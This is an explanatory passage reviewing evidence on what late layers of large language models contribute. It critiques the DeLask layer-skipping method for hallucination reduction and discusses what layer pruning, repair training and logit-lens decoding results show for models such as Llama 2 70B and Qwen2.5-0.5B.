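Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, argue that false statements tend to arise in late layers, which suggests skipping the layers responsible. Their method, DeLask, uses the logit lens to record how each layer changes the probabilities. If a layer's change points strongly against that of the layer before, they treat it as a likely source of error and blend its output with its input:

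new state = α × output + (1 − α) × input

The formula for α depends on how sharp the reversal is, but with the best settings in the paper it always gives a value between 0.497 and 0.500, so DeLask roughly halves the update of every layer it flags. It works only on layers from the middle upwards, and it excludes the last layer because skipping it disrupts the probabilities.

The gains are small. LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 39.7% to 41.7%, and its GSM8K score rose by half a point. The 41.7% comes from using the threshold and scaling factor that did best on that same test. The paper also gives a TruthfulQA baseline of 27.7%, which is presumably a misprint.

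A reversal between layers doesn't specifically indicate falsehood either. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* found that neighbouring layers routinely counteract each other in Llama 3. DoLa, which gives extra weight to whatever late layers changed, also raised TruthfulQA scores in its original paper. If both strengthening and weakening the late layers can improve a score, the score is poor evidence about whether those layers add truths or falsehoods.

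### Why the damage is hard to interpret

A layer above the cut receives inputs that differ in both direction and length from those it received in training. Normalisation removes the length of the stream from each sublayer's input, so a layer adds an update of much the same size whether the stream is long or short. Kaplan's fitted maps suggest that states halfway through Qwen2.5-0.5B are only about a tenth as long as the final ones. If such a state is fed straight into the last layer, that layer's update could outweigh everything the earlier layers computed. This may be why the crude rule of Gromov and colleagues worked only with repair. When an unrepaired model loses an ability, the loss is therefore weak evidence that the missing layers contained that ability.

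Retraining a model after removing layers creates the opposite problem, because it can move a function into the layers that remain. Even if the model can do sums again after training on 10,000 examples, the removed layers may well have done them originally. Failure to recover is more informative, but how informative depends on how much training the model gets.

Self-repair, such as the Hydra effect, also hides damage. It may explain two conflicting results on HellaSwag. Song and colleagues found that removing any single middle or late layer from Llama-3.1-8B barely changed its score, whereas Llama 2 70B got worse as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed a block of layers. A model may be able to compensate for one missing layer but not for several, though this is only a guess because the two studies used different models.

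### Evidence on the four claims

Halfway up the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B, the ordinary unembedding gave an acceptable token at most about 1% of the time. With a trained map, the figure was 61–78%, depending on the type of text. For most tokens, a plausible candidate is therefore available by the middle layers, but not in a format the unembedding can decode. This supports a loose version of the claim and fits conversion better than refinement. The result doesn't extend to the digits of a calculation, where many candidates are plausible but only one is correct.

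Removing or skipping late layers changes brackets, calibration and the point at which a model stops writing, but it also changes the numbers the model writes. So in at least some models, late layers affect the content of arithmetic answers, not just their form. Pruning can't show how often late layers change content on ordinary text, because the average loss combines changes in form and content.

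Llama 2 70B's MMLU results are strong evidence that most of its late layers supply no knowledge needed to choose the right letter. For arithmetic, weaker evidence suggests that late layers do supply needed information. If a pruned model still had the right digit in an unreadable format, repair should restore it fairly easily, but repair recovered only about half of what was lost. Kaplan also tried replacing the trained map with a small neural network, which raised the share of acceptable tokens only from 63.8% to 64.5%. This suggests that the missing information wasn't there to decode. But the network had mostly memorised its training examples, so a decoder trained on more text might find more.

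The easiest layers to remove run from roughly the middle of the stack to just before the last layer. Song and colleagues found that removing certain single attention heads from the last layer of Qwen3-8B lowered its GSM8K accuracy by about 60 percentage points. Damaging a layer that only put a finished answer into the right format could lower accuracy as much, so the size of the drop doesn't show whether the last layer contributes content. How many of the layers below it can be removed depends on the task. Llama 2 70B can do without 40% of its layers on MMLU, but on GSM8K it lost some accuracy with every block that Gromov and colleagues removed.
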